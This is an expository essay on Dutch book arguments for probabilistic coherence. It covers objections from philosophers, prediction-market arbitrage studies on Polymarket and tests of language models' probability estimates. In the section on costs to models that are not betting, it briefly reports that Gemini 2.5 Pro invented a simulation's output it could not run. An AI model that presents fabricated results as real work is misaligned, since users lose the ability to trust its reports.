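A market trader sells nothing on wet days, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her if it rains. She gives rain a weight of one half. For small amounts, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to her score. Paying q dollars for it lowers her score by 0.5 × 2q + 0.5 × q = 1.5q, since she pays whether or not it rains. She will pay up to 2/3 of a dollar for the ticket. By the same calculation, she will pay up to 1/3 of a dollar for a ticket on no rain.

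Her prices total one, and no bettor can make a Dutch book against them, but they still misstate her weights. Comparing the rain ticket with bets on an urn gives the same wrong answer. If the draw has nothing to do with the weather, a dollar won from the urn is worth 1.5 to her on average, so she values the rain ticket the same as a bet on drawing black from an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are black.

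Her choices about small money bets depend only on the product, in each branch, of her weight and the value of a dollar to her. She bets just as if she valued a dollar equally rain or shine and gave rain a weight of 2/3. A prize worth the same to her in both branches would solve the problem, but her bets alone don't show which prizes those are. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, note that the standard theorems assume utilities that don't vary between branches, so they would assign the wrong weights to someone like her.

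A bet can also change what it is supposed to measure. In an example that Hájek adapts from Colin Howson, you think you are unlikely to know that the CIA is spying on you, given that it is, because its agents are good at hiding. Yet you would pay a high price for a ticket on "I know about it", conditional on "they are spying on me", because you will know about the spying once you learn that the condition holds. The price reflects what you expect to know when the bet is settled, while your weight concerns what you would know without the bet.

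### Later payment and separate buying and selling prices

Suppose a winning ticket on a coin toss pays $1 a year from now, and an agent can earn 5% interest in the meantime. With weights of one half, the agent will pay 0.5/1.05 = $0.476 today for each of the heads and tails tickets, or $0.952 for both. If it sells both at those prices, it will owe the buyer $1 next year, but it can invest the $0.952 and have the dollar by then. It has in effect borrowed at 5%, the same rate it earns, so it loses nothing.

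To correct for the delay, we can divide the ticket's price by the price of a guaranteed dollar next year, which gives 0.476/0.952 = 0.5, or the agent can agree on the price now and pay it when the ticket pays. Without a correction, prices can be very far from weights. A person with no interest in what happens after her death would pay nothing for a ticket that pays in 200 years, however sure she was of winning. In *The Insufficiency of the Dutch Book Argument*, Rowbottom (2007) argues from reasonable betting behavior that a rational agent could assign a betting "probability" of zero to something it is sure will happen. He concludes that betting prices don't measure degrees of belief.

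An agent may also have no single price. It might buy a ticket on rain next month at 0.4 or less, sell one at 0.6 or more, and do neither in between. One explanation is that it has *imprecise weights*, a range of probabilities that it considers reasonable, and it buys or sells only if the price looks good on every probability in that range.

Such an agent is safe from a Dutch book if at least one set of probabilities lies between its buying and selling prices for every event. Under those probabilities, every bet it accepts has an average gain of zero or more, so the bets can't add up to a loss in every branch. Its buying prices on a full set of branches may therefore total less than one, and its selling prices may total more than one.

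Caution can also leave the agent worse off. Suppose it will pay at most 0.4 for a ticket on rain and at most 0.4 for one on no rain, and somebody offers it both at 0.45 each. If it judges each offer separately, it refuses both and passes up a certain gain of 0.1.

A gap between buying and selling prices does not prove that the weights are imprecise, because the logarithmic agent had exact weights and would still buy at $38.20 and sell at $61.80. We can tell the two cases apart by lowering the stakes. Relative to the prize, the logarithmic agent's gap almost disappears with a $1 ticket, but a gap caused by imprecise weights stays as wide as before. Armendt accepts that real beliefs are vague and still defends rules for precise ones, arguing that good rules for precise beliefs indirectly guide vaguer beliefs. The philosopher Henry Kyburg took the opposite view.

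### Whether a package is worth the sum of its parts

A Dutch book against weights that aren't additive uses several bets, and it works only if the agent values them together at the sum of their separate prices. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent has no obligation to value them that way.

In an example from Armendt, you have $2, the bus costs $1, and you would rather take a taxi, which costs $6. You would risk $1 on a die landing on six for a chance to win $6, and you would accept the same bet on five. It is sensible to accept either bet alone but refuse to take both, because if you lost both you would have to walk home.

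For example, suppose the logarithmic agent has bought the heads ticket for $38.20. It now has $161.80 if the coin lands heads and $61.80 if it lands tails, which is as good for it as the $100 it started with. Adding a tails ticket would leave it with $161.80 minus that ticket's price, however the coin lands. It will therefore pay up to $61.80 for the tails ticket, which was worth only $38.20 to it before it bought the heads ticket. The two tickets together cost $100, which is what the pair is certain to pay. Per dollar of payout, the agent's prices total 1 when it buys the tickets in sequence, compared with 0.76 when it prices each separately.

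So Schick is right about money. But if the tickets pay in utility, the effect disappears for any agent that multiplies and adds, because a ticket that adds one unit of utility on tails raises the score by w(tails), whatever the agent already holds. Anyone who still denies that the values add up is rejecting this way of scoring, not just a particular set of weights.

Schick's objection also doesn't justify weights of 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose an agent with these weights values each dollar equally and has paid $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Adding a matching ticket on tails would guarantee it $1, so it could refuse to pay more than $0.40 for the second ticket. That would protect it from the bettor. But it would still swap one apple for 0.8 apples on heads and 0.81 on tails, because it values that offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 1.047 apples. This is a single offer, so the loss doesn't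 depend on how the bettor combines bets.

Armendt has a different reply. People usually give extra weight to combined losses because large losses hurt more than small ones. Anyone who does so for this reason should already have objected to the argument's assumption that someone who risks $1 to win $6 will also risk $2 to win $12, because doubling a bet on one event combines losses just as betting on two events does. He therefore thinks the package objection is mostly this earlier objection in another form, and that it applies to the very idea of a degree of belief that doesn't vary with the stakes. He admits that his reply doesn't cover packages worth more than their parts. For example, someone might pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that cover the same risks.

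Hájek describes a case that doesn't depend on the size of the prizes. You are confident that Labour will win the election and that your wife is in a good mood. But she hates you betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes a bet on her good mood less likely to win. Excluding such cases from the argument wouldn't work, he says, because someone's only faulty weights might be for events like these.

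Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne conclude that a rational agent can be open to a Dutch book made of infinitely many bets. In their story, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden. She is better off eating any given piece, whatever she does with the others, but eating them all is a disaster.

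### Agents that refuse to bet

An agent with faulty weights can avoid every Dutch book by not betting. It may also know that no clever bettor is around to exploit it. Hájek compares the bare possibility of a sure loss to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice, which anyone who goes there faces but which is no reason to stay away.

In 1976 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to close this gap by considering an agent that has to post betting prices and let an opponent choose the stakes and which side to take. Even then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the agent may escape if the opponent would need to know some very complicated logic to find the Dutch book. And even if the agent has good reason to post coherent prices in this unusual situation, its beliefs could still be incoherent.

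The opponent could also take the losing side, as in Hájek's Czech book. His repair, which lets agents accept favorable bets as well as fair ones, does not help when the opponent trades only at the posted prices and is known to be generous. If a friend will buy both coin tickets from the agent at any price, the agent gains 9 by posting prices of 5 and 5. We can learn nothing about its weights from such prices. The agent no longer has this reason to inflate its prices if the opponent wants to win and chooses a side after seeing them.

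Refusing to bet is a weaker defense when the choice isn't a literal bet. The walker can't avoid choosing whether to take the umbrella, because leaving it at home is one of the options. The agent whose weights totaled 0.9 did refuse an offer, and ended up a tenth of an apple worse off as a result.

Accepting a sure loss isn't always a mistake. Losing a penny for certain is better than a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars. Hájek reports that Patrick Maher distinguishes accepting a sure loss from choosing a dominated option, and considers only the second irrational. Accepting a Dutch book is irrational by this standard when the agent could have turned down all the bets and been better off in every branch.

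An agent's prices can also differ from its weights when it bets on claims of logic or mathematics. Suppose an agent hasn't calculated the billionth decimal digit of π and must post a price for a bet that the digit is even. One half seems the reasonable weight. But if it posts that price, an opponent who has calculated the digit is certain to win 0.5 from it. If the agent posts 0 or 1 instead, it loses nothing if it guesses right and 1 if it guesses wrong. By its own weights, its average loss is 0.5 at any of these prices, but only 0 and 1 give it a chance of losing nothing. An agent that cared only about avoiding a sure loss would therefore have to claim a certainty it doesn't have. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, the rules still apply to the branches the agent can't rule out, so weights of 0.5 on "even" and 0.6 on "odd" would be faulty.

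### Valuing one thing under two descriptions

Many philosophers think the objections about refusing to bet miss the point of the argument. They read the Dutch book as a vivid illustration of a fault that the agent has even if it never meets a bettor. They trace this idea to Ramsey, who wrote that the choices of somebody who broke the laws of probability "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". He called that absurd and mentioned the cunning bettor only afterwards.

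The agent that priced rain at 0.5, but its two parts at 0.3 each, valued the same payments at 0.5 under one description and 0.6 under the other. Armendt calls this *divided-mind inconsistency*. The bettor only exploits it, by selling the agent the payments at the higher price and buying them back at the lower one.

He explains the other rules the same way. Pricing a ticket certain to pay $1 at anything other than $1 means valuing it differently from a gift of $1. He also allows that other goals can outweigh the fault. For example, if somebody offers a large reward for being inconsistent, it is rational to take the reward, but the beliefs are still flawed.

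This reading doesn't cover every way of breaking the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent can break them without giving the same thing two values, for instance by being equally confident in every claim. The reading also doesn't remove the package objection, because the agent may deny that the two separate prices of 0.3 commit it to valuing the pair at 0.6. Hájek adds that equivalent descriptions are still distinct. An agent that doesn't notice the equivalence may lack knowledge of logic rather than contradict itself.

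The philosopher David Christensen also worried about defining belief by betting. Someone who is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow seems to be making a mistake in her thinking, whatever she wants and however she bets. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), a blog post that discusses his work, gives the example of being confident that your partner loves you. You might accept a bet on it, but you would also feel joy, make plans together and expect to be together in five years. None of these is obviously what makes your state of mind a degree of belief, so defining belief by betting seems arbitrary.

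Christensen (1996) therefore tried to make the argument independent of behavior. He claimed only that a degree of belief *sanctions* certain bets as fair, meaning that it justifies judging them fair. He later restricted this claim to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argued that if a simple agent's beliefs sanction bets that are certain to lose money overall, the beliefs are defective. If the fault is in the beliefs themselves, they are defective in everyone who has them. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach similarly identified a degree of belief with the odds that an agent considers fair. Bets that together guarantee a loss to one side can't all be fair, so an agent with incoherent degrees of belief makes judgments of fairness that can't all be correct, much like a person who believes two contradictory statements.

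Maher criticized both versions. Against Howson and Urbach, he argued that one can't explain what makes a bet fair without mentioning preferences and utility, which they had hoped to avoid. Weatherson's *Begging the Question and Bayesians* summarizes Maher's broader complaint that such arguments tend to assume what their most interesting opponents deny. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might give heads and tails a weight of 0.3 each to show how little evidence she has. She can say that 0.3 is a fair price for either ticket alone and 1 is a fair price for the pair. The argument depends on fair prices adding up, which she has already rejected. Weatherson argues that the same criticism applies to Maher's own argument for probabilities, which starts from rules about preferences.

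Even for the simple agents, whether a bet is good or bad depends on both what they believe and what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore objects that the sure loss doesn't show that the beliefs alone are to blame, and that the same beliefs might be harmless in an agent with different preferences.

### Other numbers that fit the same choices

Suppose an agent's choices fit expected utility perfectly, with a weight of one half on each side of a coin. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same choices also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, as long as we change the rule for scoring options to match.

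For example, suppose the agent's degree of belief in a branch is b = p², so each side of the coin gets 0.25 and the two total 0.5. If the agent scores options by adding up √b × u, it makes the same choices as before, because √b = p.

Meacham and Weisberg use a more extreme function, f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2:

| Probability | Degree of belief under f |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
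| 0.75 | 2 |
| 1 | infinite |

These numbers can be negative, have no upper limit and don't add the way probabilities do, but they put events in the same order as the probabilities. An agent that had them could recover p as 1 − 1/(f + 2) and then multiply by utilities as usual. It would respond to any offer of apples or tickets just as an agent that used probabilities from the start would.

This undermines Christensen's argument in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001). He proposed that if someone is more confident in B than in A, she ought to prefer a prize on B to the same prize on A. A theorem supplies a single probability function that fits all her preferences, and he concluded that her degrees of belief should match it. But his principle uses only the order of her degrees of belief, which f preserves. The theorem shows that only one *probability* function fits her preferences,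 but it doesn't rule out other kinds of function.

Zynda's own response is that only the features shared by all the fitting functions are real. The agent does think rain is more likely than snow, but how much more likely is a matter of notation. On this view, the rules for belief concern only order. For example, if A is more likely than B, and C excludes both, then "A or C" must be more likely than "B or C". Meacham and Weisberg object that we then couldn't say that someone considers one thing *much* more likely than another, or that one person is more confident of something than another. They argue that we need such differences to explain, for instance, why some choices take people longer than others.

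They also doubt that we can tell what is inside an agent from the pattern its behavior fits. A cash machine behaves like a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. They say that if the conclusion is only that an agent should act *as if* it used probabilities, it adds nothing to the rules about preferences that the argument started from.

Zynda's point is a weaker objection when the question is what an agent may multiply by. The agent that stores 0.25 for each side of a coin takes the square root before multiplying, so it still multiplies utility by 0.5. The rules apply to that number and don't restrict how an agent records its confidence, just as the rule for adding lengths doesn't stop anybody from writing down their squares.

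Utilities that vary between branches are a more serious problem, because they leave even the numbers the agent multiplies by undetermined. Take the weights of 0.6 on heads and 0.7 on tails again, and suppose that an apple is worth 5/6 to the agent on heads and 5/7 on tails. The products are 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 and 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. Having an apple whichever way the coin lands scores 1, and having 0.8 apples scores 0.8, so the agent turns down the trade that the original agent accepted. Any positive weights can produce sensible choices if the utilities compensate for them. The weights must be probabilities only if the agent scores by multiplying and adding, and the same outcome has the same utility in every branch.

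## Applying the test to prediction markets and language models

An agent with faulty prices loses money only when somebody makes the trades that guarantee the loss. Researchers have looked for such losses in prediction markets, where people trade tickets on elections and sports for real money. They have also applied the betting test to the probabilities that language models produce, although nobody trades at those prices.

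### How Polymarket's tickets should add up

Polymarket is a prediction market that settles its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can reconstruct who bought what. Every outcome has a YES ticket, which pays $1 if the outcome happens, and a NO ticket, which pays $1 if it doesn't. If exactly one of a set of outcomes must happen, exactly one YES ticket will pay, so the YES prices should total $1. The YES and NO prices for each outcome should also total $1.

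Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and the YES tickets on them cost $0.30, $0.30 and $0.35. A trader can buy one of each for $0.95 and is certain to receive $1. If the YES tickets instead cost $0.50, $0.30 and $0.30, they total $1.10, and the trader buys the NO tickets. Each NO ticket costs $1 minus the YES price, so the three cost $0.50, $0.70 and $0.70, or $1.90 altogether. Two of the candidates will lose, so the NO tickets pay $2 and the trader gains $0.10. In both cases the gain is the difference between the YES total and $1. The trades carry some risk in practice, because the trader has to buy the tickets one at a time and the last price may move before the set is complete.

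### An estimate of $40 million

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched for these trades in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025, a year that included a US presidential election. They first measured how often the totals were wrong, using average prices from completed trades and ignoring small gaps and moments when any ticket cost more than $0.95. For 7,051 of 17,218 outcomes (41%), YES and NO together cost too little at least once. In 662 of 1,578 markets with several exclusive outcomes (42%), the YES total was too low or too high at least once. The largest gap in each of these markets averaged about 40 cents on the dollar.

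Gaps that large may partly come from the method. When nobody traded a ticket, the researchers carried its last price forward for up to two and a half hours and then set the price to zero. If YES has just traded at $0.60 and nobody has bought NO for three hours, the recorded total is $0.60, even if somebody is offering NO at $0.40.

They then estimated what traders actually earned. They grouped each account's purchases and sales within a window of 950 blockchain blocks. They put this window at about an hour, though at two seconds a block it is closer to half an hour. They counted a group as a profit if its tickets were together worth more than they had cost.

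| Trade | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying YES and NO on one outcome for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Selling YES and NO on one outcome for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Buying YES across exclusive outcomes | $11.1 million |
| Buying NO across exclusive outcomes | $17.3 million |
| Selling YES or NO across exclusive outcomes | $0.6 million |
| Combining tickets from two related markets | $0.1 million |

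The total is just under $40 million. One account made $2 million of it, and the top ten made about a fifth.

The last row is a test of additivity. One market might sell tickets on which party wins the presidency while another sells tickets on the winning margin. The tickets on every possible Republican margin should together cost the same as the ticket on a Republican win. Finding such pairs is hard. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of election markets, and it classified 1,576 as related. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and a manual check left only 13.

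### An estimate of $1.12 million

In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) estimated a much smaller profit, $1.12 million. They examined 259 million trades in 32,702 events listed up to the end of 2025, along with a small set of older markets. They distinguish a gain that the payoffs imply from one that a trader can collect before the event is settled.

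The difference comes from a conversion that Polymarket offers in one direction only. With candidates A, B and C, a NO ticket on A and a NO ticket on B together pay the same as a dollar plus a YES ticket on C:

| Winner | NO on A and NO on B | $1 and YES on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| B | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| C | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Polymarket will exchange the two NO tickets for the dollar and the YES ticket at any time. A trader who finds the NO tickets too cheap can buy them, convert them, sell the YES ticket, and have the money back within minutes. Polymarket doesn't offer the reverse conversion, so a trader who buys all three YES tickets for $0.95 usually has to wait until the election is over to collect the dollar. As with the coin tickets that paid a year later, a total below $1 may reflect the wait rather than any fault in the prices.

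The researchers replayed the offers on Polymarket from a sample of hours in April and May 2026. They found 2,098 stretches in which YES tickets were too cheap compared with NO tickets, and only 36 in which NO tickets were too cheap. They analyzed the durations of 624 stretches. More than half (366) lasted at least 50 minutes, too long to time exactly within an hour of data. Among the rest, the median was 16 seconds for the 253 stretches in which YES tickets were too cheap and 8 seconds for the five in which NO tickets were. Five cases are too few to compare durations, but the difference in frequency is what we would expect if traders quickly remove mispricings that pay at once and leave those that pay later.

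In an older version of Polymarket without the conversion, the two kinds of fault were about equally common, and roughly 40% lasted more than 50 minutes. The older version also had far less trading and set prices differently, so the conversion may not be the only reason for the change.

Nearly all of the estimated profit, $1.086 million, came from conversions. Complete sets of tickets that would pay at settlement brought in $32,000. The estimate excludes 75 conversions that three accounts made within seven minutes in December 2025, for an apparent profit of $381,748, because these looked more like arranged transfers than ordinary trading. The median profit per conversion fell from about a dollar in the first half of 2024 to about eight cents in early 2026.

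### Why the two estimates differ

The periods covered don't explain the gap. When Gebele and colleagues applied their own criteria to the same twelve months that Saguillo and colleagues studied, they got $291,424, less than a hundredth of the earlier figure.

About $10.6 million of the earlier figure comes from buying or selling YES and NO on the same outcome. Gebele and colleagues left these trades out because Polymarket runs a single list of offers for both tickets. An offer to buy YES at $0.60 is also an offer to sell NO at $0.40, so the two prices can hardly fail to add up to $1. In a week of data with 308 million messages, they found only 20 isolated mismatches, which they attribute to errors in the data feed.

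The other $29 million comes from markets with several outcomes. Saguillo and colleagues allowed a trader to leave out unlikely outcomes and estimated what the missing tickets would have cost. A trader who does this loses if one of those outcomes happens. Gebele and colleagues counted a purchase only if the trader bought every outcome within ten minutes, or converted the tickets within about ten seconds of buying them.

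The length of the window matters even when the set is complete. Suppose a trader buys YES at $0.40. News then raises YES to $0.60 and lowers NO to $0.40, and she buys NO. She has paid $0.80 for a guaranteed dollar, although the two prices always totaled a dollar. Her profit came from taking a risk before the news. Over a half-hour window, that profit looks the same as one from incoherent prices. A trader who guessed wrong has no such profit to count.

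The smaller estimate is therefore better evidence about prices that were incoherent at one moment. It probably misses some real cases, such as when traders took longer than ten minutes to complete a set.

### Seven gaps in 173 basketball games

In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) looked at offers instead of completed trades. For a month in early 2026, they recorded the best offers on 173 games about every four or five seconds. They found 37 occasions when the two sides of a market added up wrongly. Thirty of these came after the game had ended, when the professional traders had left and only outdated offers remained. The other seven lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, about the time between two recordings, so the study could have missed many shorter ones. Somebody who put at most $100 into each of the seven would have made $210 in total. Some of the seven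 may be data errors of the kind Gebele and colleagues found.

Faults between related markets were more common. A team can't win by two or more points without winning, so a ticket on the larger margin should never cost more than a ticket on the win. Suppose the win ticket costs $0.60 and the larger-margin ticket costs $0.62. A trader buys the win ticket and, for $0.38, a ticket against the larger margin, which pays if the team loses or wins by exactly one point. Together the two tickets cost $0.98 and pay at least $1, or $2 if the team wins by exactly one point.

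Cheng and colleagues found 290 such cases, almost all of them during play, when prices were out of line 0.18% of the time. The median return was about 1%. In three quarters of the cases, a trader could buy only about 15 tickets on average, for a profit of about 15 cents at that return. None of the 290 cases ended in the $2 payout.

### Who loses when a market is incoherent

The losers in these trades may each have coherent weights and simply disagree with one another about the outcome. Suppose three traders each sell a YES ticket on a different candidate for $0.30. Someone buys all three for $0.90 and is certain to gain $0.10. The trader whose candidate wins loses $0.70, and the other two gain $0.30 each, so as a group the traders lose $0.10 whoever wins.

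The three market studies provide evidence that people collect guaranteed gains when prices fail to add up. But a market's prices come from many people, and none of the studies checks whether the individual traders who lost had coherent prices.

### Asking a language model in separate conversations

A language model raises a similar question, because it may answer thousands of people at once without access to its other answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests three models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the smaller Gemma 4, and the older Qwen 2.5. Linus Filbry and two colleagues at Oxford wrote 30 scenarios based on real forecasting questions, ten for each of three rules. The rules are that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one (normalisation), that a stricter condition can't be more likely than a looser one (monotonicity), and that two descriptions of the same event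 must get the same probability.

Gemini gave these answers when each question came in a new conversation:

| Rule | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% |
| Monotonicity | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026: 60% | At least 75%: 80% |
| Same event, two descriptions | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

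If Gemini had to trade at these prices, a bettor could sell it both Taiwan tickets for 1.23 and pay out 1.

When the researchers asked the related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios were exploitable for almost every combination of model and rule. They then asked the questions one after another in the same conversation, so that the model's input included its earlier answers. The share of exploitable scenarios fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma.

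The high rates partly reflect a strict standard, since any difference counted as a failure, however small, and the models' answers included some randomness. Each monotonicity scenario had six thresholds, so 15 pairs could come out in the wrong order. One pair of descriptions also doesn't quite match. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's 70% for blocking restrictions on postal voting and 60% for striking them down could both be reasonable. But gaps like the one on Taiwan are too large to dismiss for these reasons.

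The improvement within one conversation also has more than one explanation. A model that has just answered 35% can get the second answer by subtracting from 100%. This shows that it can apply the rule, but not that it had a settled estimate before the first question. The researchers suggest that the models can apply elementary probability, but that separate conversations lack a common representation to keep the answers consistent.

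### What counts as one agent

If each conversation is treated as a separate agent, the better models are mostly coherent, and their conflicting answers are like the disagreement between the three traders. But the same program produces every answer and receives no news between conversations, so one could also treat the model as a single agent, in which case it is incoherent much of the time.

A Dutch book requires a single party to accept all the bets. If an insurance company used Gemini to quote prices and honored whatever each conversation produced, a customer could open two conversations and bet against both answers. The company would lose $0.23 on each pair of Taiwan tickets, even though each conversation was coherent on its own. If two unrelated people consult the model and place their own bets, they may lose money between them, but neither has accepted a Dutch book.

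The same reasoning applies to a person who states different prices on different days. If she learned something in between, the prices reflect different states of knowledge, like the two purchases of the trader who waited for good news. If she learned nothing and has to honor both prices, she bears the loss.

### Newer models and a larger test

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and divided the next day's possible return into four ranges. They then asked for the probability of each of the 14 events these ranges can form, using a separate session for each event. Finally, they used a linear program to find the largest guaranteed gain per dollar staked.

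All 15 models were exploitable. The most coherent, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, had an average guaranteed gain of 0.2 cents per dollar. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average gain of 20 cents. Since the gain equals the smallest change needed to make the prices coherent, some of Mistral's probabilities would have to change by 20 percentage points on average. Rounding can account for at most 0.005 cents. Andrews and Sarkar describe these gains as a measure of incoherence, not as money anyone could have made.

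In one of its worse sets of answers, GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "one or the other". The two parts total only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole gains 0.0111 whatever happens.

Further experiments with this model give some idea of the causes:

- Random variation explains little. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions helped only modestly.
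- Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated the incoherence. Asking about an event together with its opposite reduced it, but asking about two less closely related events together increased it.
- Questions that linked two stocks or several days made the answers less coherent.
- Irrelevant remarks could increase the incoherence about tenfold. One of the most harmful was that the person asking knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Even a remark about having had coffee that morning made the answers less coherent.

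A remark like the one about 70% may do harm by pulling every answer in the same direction. If it raises the probabilities of both an event and its opposite, they will total more than one.

### Good calibration with incoherent answers

Developers usually check a model's probabilities for *calibration*, which means that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can pass this check without being coherent. A model that answers 40% of questions correctly and always reports 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if it gives three different answers to the same question on three attempts, its confidence in them totals 120%, which is incoherent because at most one can be right.

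A Qwen reasoning model answered 1,500 factual questions 16 times each, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. As in the other tests, it rated each answer without seeing the rest. The probabilities for the different answers to a question should have added up to 1, but their total was off by about 5 on average, because the model gave almost every answer a probability close to 1.

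They also tried measuring the model's confidence by the share of its 16 attempts that agreed on an answer. These shares total one automatically, but they broke a different rule. The researchers compared the model's confidence on questions that required two facts with its confidence on the second half alone, after giving it the first fact. The second half should be easier, yet in 31% of cases the model was more confident about the whole question. This result is harder to interpret because the shares may not reflect the bets the model would accept. In another recent audit, Li and Sreedhar (2026) look for arbitrage without waiting for outcomes.

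### The cost to a model that isn't betting

Faulty probabilities can also put a model at a disadvantage when no one is betting against it. In a second experiment in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models had to identify an invented protein by choosing laboratory tests. They received all the relevant probabilities in advance and, after each result, stated a new probability for every candidate. The correct probabilities could be calculated from the information they had.

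After one test result in a small example, Gemma 4 without its reasoning mode gave two proteins probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357. The correct values were 0.967 and 0.033. Its numbers add up to one, so they pass the first check, but they break the product rule because they don't follow from the starting probabilities and the test result. In the main experiment, five models without reasoning ended up giving the right protein, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than a program that calculated correctly and chose its own tests. With reasoning turned on, Gemma 4 matched the program in the simpler version of the task.

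A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but could not run one, so in one example it made up the output and gave 85% to a protein that should have had 26%. Once it could run code, it matched the correct program.

More coherent models also tend to forecast better. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rankings by coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. This doesn't prove that incoherence causes the errors, since a more capable model may do better at both. Training can improve coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), by Isaiah Andrews, cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced opportunities for arbitrage.

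## Whether every undominated choice can be read as using weights

All the tests so far start with an agent that already multiplies values by weights, or that names prices from which we infer weights. An agent that always picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad does neither. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky writes that, as far as he understands it, the real argument for multiplying is the *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. He adds that he doesn't know how to reduce the theorem to a simple demonstration, but when there are only two branches, we can demonstrate it with a picture.

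### A picture with two branches

Suppose the branches are "rain" and "dry", and an agent can choose (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1, 1). The first number in each pair is the option's utility in the rain branch, and the second is its utility in the dry branch.

None of the options (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) dominates another, but no weights make (1, 1) the best. If w is the weight on rain and 1 − w the weight on dry, the options score 4w, 4(1 − w) and 1. For (1, 1) to score at least as high as the other two, w must be at most 1/4 to match (4, 0) and at least 3/4 to match (0, 4), which is impossible.

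An agent that judges each option by its worst outcome would choose (1, 1) here, but it can do better by tossing a fair coin and taking (4, 0) on heads and (0, 4) on tails. The toss gives an average utility of 2 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, or (2, 2), which beats (1, 1) in both branches.

If (3, 3) replaces (1, 1), the new option scores 3 whatever the weights are. It scores at least as high as (4, 0) if w is at most 3/4, and at least as high as (0, 4) if w is at least 1/4. So (3, 3) is the best option for any weight on rain from 1/4 to 3/4, although it ties with another option at each end of that range. No coin toss between the options dominates it either, because the two utilities of any mixture total at most 6, and an option that dominated (3, 3) would have a higher total.

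The complete class theorem generalises this. If an agent can randomise, and no option or mixture of options dominates its choice, then some non-negative weights make that choice the best. The proof uses a graph of the options, with utility in the rain on the x-axis and utility in the dry on the y-axis.

1. Each option is a point, and a coin toss between two options is a point on the line that joins them. (A biased coin gives a point nearer one end.) With (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3), the options and their mixtures fill a triangle.
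2. Anything that dominates (3, 3) lies above it, to its right, or both. No part of the triangle lies there.
3. We can therefore draw a straight line through (3, 3) with the triangle on one side and all the improvements on the other. One such line is 3x + y = 12.
4. The numbers multiplying x and y are the weights. With a weight of 3 on rain and 1 on dry, (3, 3) scores 12 and nothing in the triangle scores more.

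Neither weight can be negative. If the weight on rain were negative, a point far enough to the right of (3, 3) would score less than (3, 3). But that point is an improvement, and all the improvements are on the side of the line where scores are at least as high. The weights can't both be zero either, because then there would be no line. Their total is therefore positive, and we can divide by it. This turns 3x + y = 12 into (3/4)x + (1/4)y = 3, which is the same line. Making the weights total one only sets the unit of the score, as it did for the apple trades scored on a single list of branches.

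The line can also turn about (3, 3) until it reaches x + 3y = 12, which gives rain a weight of 1/4. No line works for (1, 1), because part of the triangle lies above and to the right of that point.

Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, and Carlsmith both give this argument for any finite number of branches. With more than two branches, a flat surface replaces the line, much as in the proof of the Dutch book theorem. Demski prefers this argument to betting arguments because the agent's mistake is clear from the better option available, even if nobody exploits the agent, so the agent that chose (1, 1) can't defend itself by refusing to bet.

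In the theorem, a branch's weight sometimes has to be zero. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability of rain and receives a penalty equal to the squared error. Reporting 0 brings no penalty if it stays dry, and every other report brings some, so no report dominates it. But with a weight of w on rain, the best report is w itself, so reporting 0 is best only if w is zero. Demski originally stated the theorem with positive weights only, and corrected it after a reader gave an example like this one. This happens because the forecaster has infinitely many reports to choose from. With finitely many options to mix, every undominated choice is best under some set of positive weights. Conversely, an option that is best under positive weights is never dominated, because an option that dominated it would score higher.

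### What the theorem takes for granted

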